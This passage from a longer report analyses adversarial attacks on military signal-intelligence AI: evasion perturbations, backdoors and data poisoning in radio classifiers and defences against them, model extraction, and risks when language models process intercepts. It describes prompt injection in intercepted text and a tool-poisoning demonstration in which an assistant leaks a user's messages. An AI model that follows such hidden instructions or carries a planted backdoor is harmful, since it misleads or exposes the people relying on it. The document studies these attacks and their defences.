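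The attack is also less useful for deception than its success rate suggests. As the researchers made their universal perturbations stronger, success levelled off at 90% because the network labelled every transmission as coming from the same device. With ten devices, that label is wrong nine times out of ten, just as a single label for three radar waveforms is wrong two times out of three. As with the precomputed perturbations against modulation classifiers, an attacker could hide which radio was transmitting but not choose the false identity.

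To imitate a chosen device, the attacker needed full knowledge of the network and a separate perturbation for every transmission. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 30 dB, the network attributed 21.3% of transmissions to the chosen device. The share rose to 71.6% at 25 dB and 98.9% at 5 dB, where the perturbation has almost a third of the signal's power. These tests were also digital. They show that a brigade's fingerprint could be forged in principle, but an enemy would rarely meet the conditions they assumed.

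### The dispute over feasibility

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in about 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and signal intelligence. Software sifts the data and people check what it finds, while the enemy tries to keep the asset hidden. The researchers concluded that adversarial attacks of this kind pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers imply. The attacker needs to know too much, has trouble delivering the attack, can often do better with cheaper methods, and must fool several kinds of sensor at once.

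One signal intelligence test used a network that identified 100 Mandarin speakers from their speech with an average accuracy of 82%. A perturbation computed with full knowledge of a speech-to-text model lowered this to 70%. Adding static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. A 10% reduction in the sampling rate, which people could not hear, was enough to seriously reduce accuracy.

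The comparison supports RAND's point about cheap methods, but it put the perturbation at a disadvantage. The researchers had designed the perturbation to fool a transcription model, then tested it on speaker identification. When they sent recordings through a real radio, the received audio was too noisy to transcribe, altered or not, so that test could not distinguish a failed attack from a poor link. They did not test radar or other ELINT, and they left decoys and deception for later work. Their conclusion is therefore weak evidence about the three tasks in this section, though their reasons for it should still be addressed.

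Nobody seems to have debated the matter in print. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Ma, Zhang and colleagues cite the RAND study, but the later results bear on its four reasons.

The argument that attackers would know too little has become weaker, because perturbations now transfer between quite different networks, and universal ones do not require the attacker to know the exact signal. Even in RAND's own earlier experiment on small photographs, an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, while one who had neither its data nor its design still cut it to 18%.

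The difficulty of delivering a perturbation in practice remains a strong objection to attacks on radar recognition and transmitter identification, because the attacks described here were digital or simulated. The objection is weaker for drone detection. RAND's researchers put printed patterns on a Jeep and found that they stopped working once the camera drone climbed above about 100 feet, because they became too small in the picture. A perturbation sent from the drone itself avoids this problem because it keeps the same strength relative to the drone's signal until noise masks it.

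RAND also pointed out that even a very good attack may fail against continuous observation. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and the attack works on 99% of them, the target is detected about once every 3.3 seconds. The drone detectors would process about 117 pictures a second, so they would find the drone roughly once a second if the attack had the same success rate. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same waveform repeats and the drone hardly moves. In most of the radio tests, the detectors missed every signal. A flying drone would vary the conditions much more, and some of those conditions might expose it.

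The later studies barely address RAND's other two reasons. They compare perturbations with random noise or with other perturbations, but not with the choices a drone pilot has, such as lower transmission power, a preprogrammed route without a radio link, or the optical fibre already used in Ukraine. They also include no second sensor, such as a camera or an ordinary radar, which would detect the drone regardless of the waveform. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about imaging radar. Transmitters that feed it false information can deceive both people and software, so an enemy who has one gains little by restricting itself to signals that fool only software.

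RAND therefore still has the stronger case on whether an enemy would choose this method, but the drone experiment has made it harder to claim that the method cannot work by radio. Counter-drone detection is the best place to settle the question because the equipment is cheap and the result is easy to measure.

A decisive trial would take place outdoors, with a flying drone that carries its own perturbation transmitter and changes channels as usual. One team would build the detector from its own recordings. A second team would design the attack without access to those recordings, the network or the receiver's measurements. The drone would make many flights, each approaching from beyond the detector's range. The flights would test four conditions in random order: an unaltered signal, a signal with the perturbation, a signal with noise of the same power as the perturbation, and an unaltered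 signal at reduced power. An energy detector and a camera would run alongside.

The main measure would be the distance at which the defenders first receive a usable warning. If the perturbation shortened that distance much more than noise or reduced power did, RAND's argument about cheaper methods would fail for this task. If the camera or the energy detector still gave the warning, RAND's argument about multiple sensors would hold. The number of flights also matters, because even if the detector missed the drone on all 30 flights, the true chance of detection could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

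## Tampering with training data and models

The attacks described so far change only the signal the classifier receives. An enemy can also interfere with the classifier during training. If poisoning only makes the model less accurate, its owner will probably notice in testing. A backdoor is harder to find because the model passes ordinary tests and fails only when the attacker sends the trigger.

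### How a backdoor forms during training

Suppose developers train a classifier on 1,000 windows of QPSK and 8PSK, and an attacker has added the same faint pattern, the trigger, to 50 of the QPSK windows and changed their labels to 8PSK. At first the network learns to tell the two modulations apart without using the trigger. It might then give the correct label a score of 0.99 on the 950 clean windows, for a penalty of 0.01 each. It still classifies the other 50 as QPSK, so the false label scores only 0.01 and the penalty is 4.6 each.

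Those 50 windows now account for about 96% of the total penalty. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty, and the easiest remaining way to do that is to treat the trigger as a sign of 8PSK. This barely raises the penalty on the clean windows, which never contain the trigger. Once the model is in service, the attacker adds the trigger to a QPSK transmission and the model labels it 8PSK. Researchers judge such an attack by its success rate (the share of triggered signals that receive the attacker's chosen label) and by how little it changes the model's accuracy on clean signals.

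### Why signal intelligence is exposed

A signal intelligence service has to train its models on what the enemy transmits, so the enemy can tamper with the training data by altering its transmissions. For a rare radar, every example comes from the enemy. If analysts have only 200 recordings of that radar, ten altered transmissions make up 5% of them.

The enemy may be able to tamper with training data without false labels, by adding a distinctive feature to one radar's signal throughout peacetime and removing it in war. Analysts would label every recording correctly, but the classifier might learn to rely on the added feature. This tactic resembles a wartime reserve mode, but the radio studies described below did not test it.

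Labelled recordings are scarce, and a classifier trained under one set of conditions often does worse under another. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems in transmitter identification. Developers respond by using unlabelled recordings, starting from models trained by others, and retraining as signals change. All three let in data or models that nobody has checked closely. To save analysts' time, a service might also let its current classifier label new recordings. A successful evasion attack would then put a false label into the next version's training data.

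### Backdoors with and without false labels

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied backdoor attacks from image recognition to radio, with US Army funding. Their trigger rotates a signal's points in the I/Q plane by a fixed angle. They rotated 16-QAM windows from the public RadioML data, relabelled them as 8PSK and trained a network to tell the two modulations apart. With 100 poisoned windows, 10% of the total, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every signal-to-noise ratio. Even with 400 poisoned windows, accuracy on clean signals hardly changed.

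This trigger would be hard to deliver by radio, because distance and oscillator drift also rotate the whole signal. Without correction for this rotation, a receiver gets every burst at an arbitrary angle, but the correction may also remove the trigger. The researchers write that the attacker does not need to know the channel, but they appear to have rotated windows that already contained the simulated channel's effects.

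A false label can also reveal tampering. A rotated 16-QAM signal keeps the statistics of 16-QAM, so the result from a conventional classifier that measures those statistics would not match the label "8PSK". Huang, Liu and Wang (2023) point this out in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* and propose an attack that keeps every label correct.

Their attacker wants the network to mistake 8PSK for BPSK when a trigger t is present. The attacker starts with an 8PSK window x₁ and a BPSK window x₂, then looks for a small change p to the BPSK window that solves:

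minimise ‖g(x₁ + t) − g(x₂ + p)‖² over p, subject to |pᵢ| ≤ δ for every i

Here g is the set of numbers that the network computes internally before it assigns a label, and δ limits the change to each input number. The altered window still looks like BPSK to an analyst, who labels it BPSK, but inside the network it resembles 8PSK with the trigger. During training, the network learns to associate this internal pattern with BPSK. When the attacker later transmits the trigger on top of a real 8PSK signal, the same pattern appears and the network labels the signal BPSK.

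The attack worked almost every time when the trigger covered 40 of the 128 samples in a window, but the attacker had to poison 40% of the windows labelled BPSK (100 of 250 at each signal-to-noise ratio). The attacker also needed a trained copy of CNN2 to compute the internal numbers. Huang and colleagues assume that the victim trains on an open dataset, which a military service with its own recordings might avoid.

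An enemy could more plausibly supply 40% of a class's training examples if the class consisted of its own radios. It would still have to transmit the altered signals, and the tiny changes would have to survive noise, fading and the listener's receiver. The researchers did not test this and assumed the channel left the trigger unchanged.

### Amplifier distortion as a trigger

Younes Salmi and Hanna Bogucka of Poznan University of Technology propose a backdoor trigger that originates in the transmitter's hardware. Their *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification*, presented at a 2025 conference and posted online in 2026, concerns OFDM, which WiFi and modern mobile networks use to send data on many narrow carriers at once. The carriers sometimes add up to a peak that the power amplifier cannot reproduce, so the amplifier clips it. The attacker finds samples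 within 10% below the clipping limit and pushes them over it. The extra distortion spreads across the carriers and looks much like the amplifier's normal distortion.

The researchers simulated 10,000 OFDM symbols, each a block of 160 samples, in the usual eleven modulations, and trained CNN2 on them. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, poisoning 5% of the symbols gave the attack a success rate of about 95%. The 2019 rotation method had to poison 12% to match that rate, and another earlier method had to poison 15%. The new attack's success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB, and the poisoned model's accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of an unpoisoned model's.

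Salmi and Bogucka call the attack physical because the attacker acts before transmission. They argue that a digital attacker would have to break into the dataset, which security monitoring makes difficult. But their own attacker also has to alter the dataset, by changing the labels of the poisoned samples, and in their description even trains the model. An enemy who controls only a transmitter could create the distortion but not carry out the rest of the attack.

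The false labels may also account for some of the reported success. At the simulated power setting, a typical OFDM signal exceeds the clipping limit in about 14% of its samples without an attack, and the attacker pushes roughly another 6% over it. The relabelling rule covers both groups, so about two-thirds of the relabelled samples would have been clipped anyway. A control with false labels but no added distortion would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the trigger.

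Delivering the trigger later is also difficult. The attacker trains a second network to imitate the amplifier, uses it to estimate the trigger, and transmits that estimate at the same time as someone else's signal. This is a cover attack, so it has all the timing and phase problems described earlier. The paper cites the 2019 study as evidence that fading does not affect triggers and includes no test with a real amplifier or radio.

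### Who could change a military label

The most obvious person to tamper with training data is an insider, such as an analyst or contractor who labels recordings. An intruder in the label database could also do it, as could a company or ally that supplies labelled data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme, treats insiders as seriously as outside hackers because insiders already have access. It cites press reports that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code.

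An enemy could also influence labels without breaking into a computer if the labels come from something it controls. For example, if a service labels ships' radars with the identity each ship broadcasts by radio, a ship that broadcasts a false identity provides a false label for its own radar. The same applies to labels taken from intercepted call signs or from a position where the enemy has placed a decoy.

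Independent checks would catch crude tampering. If 5% of labels are false and a second analyst relabels 100 recordings chosen at random, the sample has over a 99% chance of including at least one false label. It would also include honest mistakes, so the analyst should look for errors that repeat the same wrong label. Relabelling works well for modulation, because the analyst can try to demodulate the signal. It works less well for transmitter identification, where the analyst may have no other evidence of which radio was transmitting. It can't detect a hidden backdoor if the labels are correct.

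In a companion paper, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) choose where in the signal to put the trigger. They replace one section of a signal at a time, measure how much the classifier's score changes, and put the trigger in the most sensitive section. At −16 dB this attack succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% and 41% for two earlier methods. At 16 dB it succeeded 80% of the time, no better than the stronger of the two. This attacker also changes labels. Salmi and Bogucka call the attack black-box, but measuring the scores requires access to the classifier's outputs or to a substitute model.

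### Looking for a backdoor

Activation clustering checks training data for poisoning after a model has been trained on it. The defender feeds every training example to the model, records the outputs of its last hidden layer and sorts them by label. If the examples under one label fall into two distinct groups, one group may be poisoned. Huang and colleagues found two groups under the BPSK label and one under 8PSK, and the method detected their hidden backdoor reliably once the trigger was large enough to work well. Unpoisoned examples can also form two groups under one label, as might happen with wideband FM if some windows contain speech and others contain pauses.

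Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also report success with clustering, separating clean from poisoned examples with more than 98% accuracy. But they drew the boundary with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns from examples already labelled as clean or poisoned, and a real defender would not have those labels. The result is encouraging because it shows that the two groups can be separated, but it does not show that a defender would have found the boundary without labels.

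The amplifier study reports that clustering failed, with a silhouette score of about 0.07, when the researchers expected a score above 0.4 for a successful detection. The silhouette score compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group; 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The low score suggests that the distortion is hard to distinguish inside the network. However, the researchers compared clean and triggered test signals, whereas the method is meant for training data under a suspect label, so the experiment did not fully test the defence.

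Trigger reconstruction, known by the name of one version, Neural Cleanse, needs only the model and some clean signals. For each label, software searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any input. A backdoor is a shortcut, so the attacker's label should need an unusually small pattern. The method turns this into an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

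MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the eleven pattern sizes from their median. If the median size is 10 and the denominator is 2, a label that needs a pattern of size 3 has an index of 3.5. An index above 2 counts as suspicious.

The amplifier study reports indices between 0.92 and 1.13 for all eleven labels, so the method flagged none of them. Salmi and Bogucka explain that software searching for a pattern to add cannot reproduce clipping. This is plausible, but the indices don't fit the usual formula, which would give the label with the median size an index of exactly zero when there are eleven labels. The researchers may have averaged several runs or used another measure, and it is hard to say how badly the method failed without knowing which.

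Input-perturbation tests such as STRIP are meant to detect triggers while the model is in use. STRIP disturbs many copies of an incoming signal in different ways and measures how much the predicted labels vary, using the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of label i. The labels should vary for an ordinary signal, while a strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's label. In the amplifier study, the average entropy was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, and detection was little better than chance. The similar entropies suggest that the disturbances stopped the trigger from working consistently. But the disturbances scattered the labels of clean signals just as much, so applying them to every signal would make the classifier unusable.

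Salmi and Bogucka's companion paper gives the same range of anomaly indices, the same entropy gap of 0.02 and the same STRIP figure of 54%, although it uses a different trigger and different simulated signals. Separate experiments are unlikely to match this closely. Until someone repeats the tests, these figures are weak evidence that the defences fail.

Pruning is a method for removing a backdoor. The defender runs clean signals through the model, finds the neurons that stay mostly inactive and deletes them, assuming that some of them respond only to the trigger. Neither paper by Salmi and Bogucka tested pruning. Amplifier clipping also occurs in clean signals, so the trigger may rely on neurons that the model needs to process those signals, and deleting them would also reduce its accuracy.

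### Bought and pretrained models

A force that keeps its recordings secret can still acquire a backdoor if it builds on someone else's model. Zhao and colleagues studied pretrained models, which learn general features from large unlabelled datasets. A user downloads one and trains a small classifier on top of it to recognise particular transmitters. The attacker takes a clean pretrained model, adds the backdoor and republishes it as an improved version.

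This attacker has neither the user's recordings nor the user's list of transmitters. The attack targets the model's internal description of a signal, which the user's classifier takes as input. The attacker collects some unlabelled signals from elsewhere, adds a short burst of fixed noise (the trigger) to a few of them and retrains the model to give those few a description chosen in advance. Clean signals keep their old descriptions. The same burst with its sign reversed can serve as a second trigger, paired with a different description.

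The user's classifier has to assign some label to each of these unfamiliar descriptions. The attacker cannot know beforehand which transmitter each trigger will be mistaken for, but several triggers with very different descriptions should produce several wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack worked on WiFi and LoRa signals and that they found no complete defence. They also designed the attack to keep working after a user retrains several layers of the downloaded model on clean data.

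Reese and colleagues describe models in public repositories that ran malicious code when opened, and security researchers who gained access to other customers' private models on two commercial platforms. Some large public datasets are stored in parts across many websites. If one of the web addresses expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the files. A checksum published with the original dataset would reveal the swap, but not poison that was in the data from the beginning.

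Update channels need the same care, since one poisoned update can reach a whole fleet. A digital signature proves that the update came from the maker and that nobody changed it on the way. But if the maker trained the model on poisoned recordings, the update will contain a backdoor and still have a valid signature.

### What TrojAI found

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a large programme to find backdoors in finished models. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the programme concentrated on finished models because developers increasingly rely on public datasets too large to check and on models that others have trained. Test teams led by the US standards institute NIST built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. Research teams then submitted detection software, which NIST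 ran on models the teams had never seen.

Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction did best in the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's learned weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but the defender needs similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Signal classifiers such as CNN2 are small, so weight analysis may suit them, and a military force could train its own comparison models.

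However, none of the programme's test rounds used radio signals, and the final report lists audio and speech among the areas it did not cover. Its other findings suggest that success would not automatically carry over to radio signals. Methods that worked on images often needed substantial changes to work on text. Detectors also overfitted to the models they had trained on and were very sensitive to ordinary settings such as the learning rate.

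False alarms were a persistent problem. Some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts that behaved like backdoors, termed "natural Trojans" in the report. Ordinary errors also caused false alarms, because a model that often mistakes one class for another can look tampered with. CNN2 already confuses 8PSK with QPSK, so a detector might flag a clean modulation classifier for the same reason.

The programme also tested weaker backdoors, which work only some of the time. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Four detectors scored 1 on large language models with strong backdoors, but their scores varied widely when the backdoors were weaker, and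 the worst did no better than guessing, although this test used only 12 models.

Whether a weak backdoor is useful depends on what the enemy wants. If a trigger works 40% of the time and attempts are independent, a crew that must hide ten bursts in a row would almost never succeed, but a decoy team that needs only one false identification in ten attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. They recommend that organisations test models with a dedicated red team or certification body, check where data and models came from, filter inputs and monitor behaviour in service. They also ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. This is reassuring, but the detectors would not catch everything, and military models are not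 in those repositories.

### Copied and captured models

An enemy that steals a model gains the full knowledge that the strongest evasion attacks require. If the enemy can't read the model's files, it can send the model many inputs, record the outputs and train a copy on them. This is called model extraction, or distillation when the copy learns from a larger model's outputs.

ExecutiveGov reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have accused six Chinese companies of copying leading US AI models on an industrial scale. The agencies advise model owners to look for unusual accounts and query volumes, make their answers to suspected copiers less useful for training, and share what they find with other companies.

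That advice is for companies that sell access to their models online, where the owner can see every query. An intelligence receiver that reports only to its own side gives an enemy far fewer chances to copy its model, until the enemy captures one. The enemy can then feed it signals through a cable without the owner seeing them. If the receiver classifies a million samples a second in windows of 128, in about 28 seconds it could label as many windows as the RadioML 2016.10A dataset contains.

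Encrypting the stored model and having the device erase it when someone opens the case would protect the files, but a captor could still leave the case closed and use the receiver normally. Requiring a key that expires after a few days would limit the time available for copying, but could disable the receiver of a friendly unit that has lost contact. After losing a receiver, the owner could retrain the remaining ones, but a new model trained on the same recordings may share many of the old one's weaknesses, because perturbations that fool one such model often fool the other.

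## Intercepted speech and text processed by language models

Operators who demodulate an unencrypted transmission get speech or text. COMINT services can collect far more of this material than their linguists can hear or read, so some use neural networks to transcribe, translate, search and summarise it. Some of these networks are language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text and can also translate it or answer questions about it. An enemy who suspects that software is processing its messages can choose its words with that in mind, which requires no special transmitters or knowledge of radio.

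### From a recording to an answer

Suppose the listener on the hill intercepts a telephone call in which an officer tells a driver, "Do not move the truck tonight." An ordinary narrowband call keeps only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Speech recognition software converts the sound into a spectrogram and writes out the words one at a time. Many recognisers calculate the probability of a transcript as a product:

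P(w₁, …, wₙ | a) = P(w₁ | a) × P(w₂ | w₁, a) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, a)

Here a is the audio and w₁ to wₙ are the words. The software predicts each word from both the audio and the words before it, so it can guess a mumbled word from its context.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If the software drops "not" from the officer's sentence, the error rate is one in six, or 17%. Writing "trucks" for "truck" also gives 17%, but only the missing "not" reverses the meaning of the order. A low error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the important words are right.

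Speaker identification runs alongside transcription. A network reduces each voice to a list of numbers, and software reports a match when two lists are similar enough. False matches are a problem when the target makes few of the recorded calls. In a hypothetical example, a commander makes 20 of the 100,000 calls that a service records in a day. A system that catches 90% of his calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 18 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones.

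Another model translates the transcript, and search software then finds passages by keyword or meaning. When an analyst asks a question, a large language model receives it with the most relevant passages and writes a reply. The tone of voice and background noise are lost by this stage, so an analyst who reads only the reply cannot tell that the officer sounded as if he were reading from a script.

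### What Unit 8200 has built

The most detailed public account of such a system concerns Unit 8200, Israel's signal intelligence unit. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit was training a large language model on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. The magazine investigated jointly with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian, and three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

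Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, publicly described part of the project in a 2024 lecture in Tel Aviv. He said that existing models handled the standard Arabic of books and news but not spoken dialects, and that his team had tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever held. OpenAI had refused the unit direct access to its model for use on an internal, offline system. After October 2023, reservists from technology companies brought the missing expertise.

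One source put the training data at 100 billion words, obtained partly through surveillance. At 150 words a minute, that is equivalent to about 67 million ten-minute calls. If only a tenth of the words came from calls, they would still amount to over a million hours of speech, too much for people to type out. Software probably transcribed much of it, in which case the language model was also trained on the software's errors.

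Smaller models were already in use. +972 Magazine reports that they classify material, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search for keywords, and that commanders in the West Bank can read the results without knowing Arabic. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarises a New York Times report, also lists audio analysis and Arabic chatbots among the unit's tools. Neither account makes clear whether these chatbots use the large model.

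The Israeli military would not answer the reporters' specific questions, saying only that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure the greatest possible accuracy. Some of the magazine's intelligence sources thought accuracy was not the most pressing issue in the West Bank, because a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone there and the software supplies many more suspects.

The Israeli military also bought commercial services. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report based on internal company data, found that the military used Microsoft and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much in March 2024 as before the October 2023 attack, with heavy use of transcription and translation. An intelligence officer said he used Microsoft's Azure cloud to search long documents for conversations between two people,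 or for people giving each other directions. Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied Azure services, including language translation, but Fortune reports that it declined to explain how its models helped the military select targets.

### What the NSA and others have disclosed

American and British agencies have disclosed less. According to +972 Magazine, the CIA has a tool similar to ChatGPT for openly available information, and British agencies are developing their own language models. Former American and British security officials told the magazine that Israel takes greater risks than their own countries in using such systems for intelligence analysis.

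Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in summer 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. He added that people would always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, but he was talking about compliance with the law, and a report that complies can still contain a wrong translation. ExecutiveGov reports that he did not identify the models the agency now uses, and its account of his remarks does not mention speech or translation.

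### Invented and mistranslated words

These systems can fail without an attacker. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its widely used speech model, can produce text that nobody said. Mednick and colleagues report that this invented text has included racial commentary and violent rhetoric. The product formula helps explain why. Faint or silent audio gives the software little information, so the next word depends mostly on the words already written, and the software may continue with a plausible sentence that has no basis in the recording. Intercepted calls often contain noise and long pauses, so they are likely to trigger this fault more often than clean speech. The company data did not show which OpenAI models the Israeli military used, so the military may not have used Whisper.

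There is some evidence of errors on real military material, but it does not include published error rates. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. According to two former senior military leaders cited in a Washington Post investigation republished by NZ Herald, an internal audit found that some Arabic-processing systems failed to interpret important slang correctly. Another audit found that a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer.

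Code words cause a related problem. Hamas operatives often said "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and one of the Post's sources said the software could not tell the two uses apart. Even a perfect translation would contain the word "watermelon". If the software flags every mention, analysts have to read many irrelevant conversations, but if it ignores the word, it misses references to bombs.

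A civilian case from 2017 shows how other evidence can seem to confirm a wrong translation. A Palestinian construction worker posted a picture of himself with a bulldozer and the Arabic for "good morning". According to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* (2017), Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew. Police knew that attackers had used such vehicles before, so the picture made the threat seem real. They arrested him and released him a few hours later. A report preserved by the AI Incident Database says the police confirmed the translation error, which any Arabic speaker could have spotted. The post was public, but an analyst working with intercepts could make the same mistake by matching a mistranslated call with an innocent photograph.

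### Altered audio and cloned voices

An attacker can add a perturbation to speech, as to a radio signal, to lower the recogniser's loss for a chosen false transcript. A person who plays the recording may still hear the original words, so the attack does the most damage when nobody listens to the audio.

Telephones and radios would remove much of an adversarial perturbation hidden in speech. Uncompressed narrowband speech takes 128,000 bits a second (8,000 samples of 16 bits). A common mobile-phone coder reduces this to 12,200 bits, and some military voice coders use only 2,400, about a fiftieth of the original. These coders keep a description of the speech and discard detail that people hardly hear, which is where an attacker would try to hide the perturbation. The attacker could design it to survive a known coder, but live speech is harder to attack because the next words are not known in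 advance.

RAND's radio test of altered speech, described earlier, was inconclusive. Plain static worked well in RAND's other tests, so an officer who wants to defeat automatic listening may do better with a poor microphone or a prearranged code than with altered speech.

Voice cloning is a more practical threat because the result only has to sound like ordinary speech. The software learns a person's voice from recordings and then speaks any text in it. An army can record its own commander far more thoroughly than the enemy can. The enemy's listening service must set its matching threshold loosely enough to recognise him on a bad line, so a clone can pass without being good enough to fool people who know him well.

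An eavesdropper who suspects that a commander's voice has been cloned cannot ask the caller to repeat a random phrase, as a bank could, because asking would reveal the interception. The narrow telephone band also removes high frequencies that might help detection software. The eavesdropper therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as the transmitter's position, its hardware fingerprint and whether the commander usually calls at that hour, and a convincing deception would have to get all of these right.

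Results on clean studio speech would be a poor measure of the risk from cloned voices. A relevant test would pass real and cloned calls through telephone codecs, then measure how many clones the system accepts when its threshold is set so that it wrongly accepts, say, 1% of other people's real voices.

### Conversations staged for the listener

The enemy can also deceive the listener with real people speaking normally. The Ukrainian soldier at Pokrovsk who pretended to be in a trench did this, apparently to human listeners. Even a perfect transcript and translation of his call would have passed on the lie.

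Language models could make it easier to stage conversations for interception, since they can write many different ones that all support the same false story. A question-answering system might retrieve ten of them and present the story as well supported. Before the Gaza war, Israeli analysts had to confirm a potential target with at least two independent sources, according to NZ Herald. If each source has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the sources are two conversations staged by the same enemy team, both are wrong and the second adds no protection. Software that counts sources needs to check whether they share an origin, which is difficult when they come from different phones.

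### Instructions hidden in intercepted text

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the intercepted text as one sequence of words. Developers can mark where the intercept begins and train the model to treat it only as material to read, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it. This is called prompt injection. For example, the sender of an email might include a sentence asking any software that reads it to leave the email out of its summary. The sender needs no access to the intelligence service's computers, because the service itself collects the email and feeds it to the model.

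Such an attacker does not know which model the service uses or how the service words its instructions to the model, and rarely sees the result. Transcription and translation may also garble the attacker's instruction, and an analyst who reads the original will probably notice it. But the attacker can repeat the instruction with almost no effort. If it works only 1% of the time and the attacker puts it in 500 messages, the chance that it works at least once is over 99%, assuming the attempts are independent. That assumption is doubtful if the same model handles every message, since it may reject them all for the same reason.

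The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives guidance to organisations that connect models to other software. It covers a common standard that lets a model search databases, run programs or send messages, and warns that hidden instructions in one component's output can influence the next component and then spread along the chain. In intelligence work, a translation model could pass an enemy's instruction to a summarising model, which might treat the text as more reliable because it came from the service's own software. The NSA recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next stage.

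### Why tools widen the damage

If a model can only write summaries, a successful injection produces a bad summary. An injection can do more harm through an agent, which is a model that chooses and uses software tools to complete a task. If the agent can search the intercept archive, edit a watch list and send reports, an enemy whose instructions it follows can misuse all three abilities.

Researchers cited by the NSA demonstrated this by connecting an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious one. Instructions in the malicious tool's description made the assistant disclose the user's messages without notice or approval. The tool showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use, so checking it once would not have been enough. The attacker in this demonstration controlled a tool, whereas an enemy under surveillance normally controls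 only the messages. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do after accepting a hostile instruction, but not of how often instructions in intercepted messages would succeed.

In another of the agency's examples, users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave an AI agent's tools access to all their projects. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private material into public projects. An AI agent that processes intelligence with similarly broad permissions could copy a secret intercept into a report for readers without the necessary clearance.

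The NSA advises organisations to separate tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, give each tool only the access it needs, restrict outgoing connections, and log every use of a tool, including the exact inputs. These measures limit the damage even when the model is fooled. The agency is more cautious about software that inspects traffic between tools, which it describes as immature. Its general guidance does not discuss intercepts or give success rates for attacks or defences.

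### Secret material inside the model

A model trained on intercepts may repeat them. Training raises the probability of each next word in the training text, and a name or number that appears many times can become almost certain. If a model correctly completes a person's nine-digit telephone number from the name alone, the match is unlikely to be luck, because a random guess would be right once in a billion tries.

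Ordinary access rules can keep someone without clearance from opening a file in an archive, but a model trained on the whole archive has no separate file to withhold. Anyone who can question the model might extract parts of the archive, and an enemy who steals the model can keep trying indefinitely. Even a fragment could reveal which telephone the service had tapped, and its owner would then stop using it. A leak from Unit 8200's model could also expose people under no suspicion, since its training data include everyday calls. +972 Magazine quotes a source who described a call about meeting someone outside a school as "gold" for training. The magazine does not report any leak from the model.

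A safer design trains the model on less sensitive text and keeps the intercepts in a searchable archive. The software checks each user's clearance before it retrieves a passage, so the model never receives material that the user is not cleared to see. However, the model may understand dialect less well, and dialect was Unit 8200's reason for training on intercepts.

### Checking an answer against its intercept

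An analyst can check a language model's answer about intercepted calls quickly if the answer links to the call it is based on. Suppose the analyst asks whether two men met on Tuesday and the model answers "yes". Listening to an archive of 10,000 three-minute calls would take 500 hours, but with a link the analyst can listen to the relevant 20 seconds and find out whether the men met or only discussed meeting. The link should lead to the audio, because a translation would repeat any mistake made in transcription or translation.

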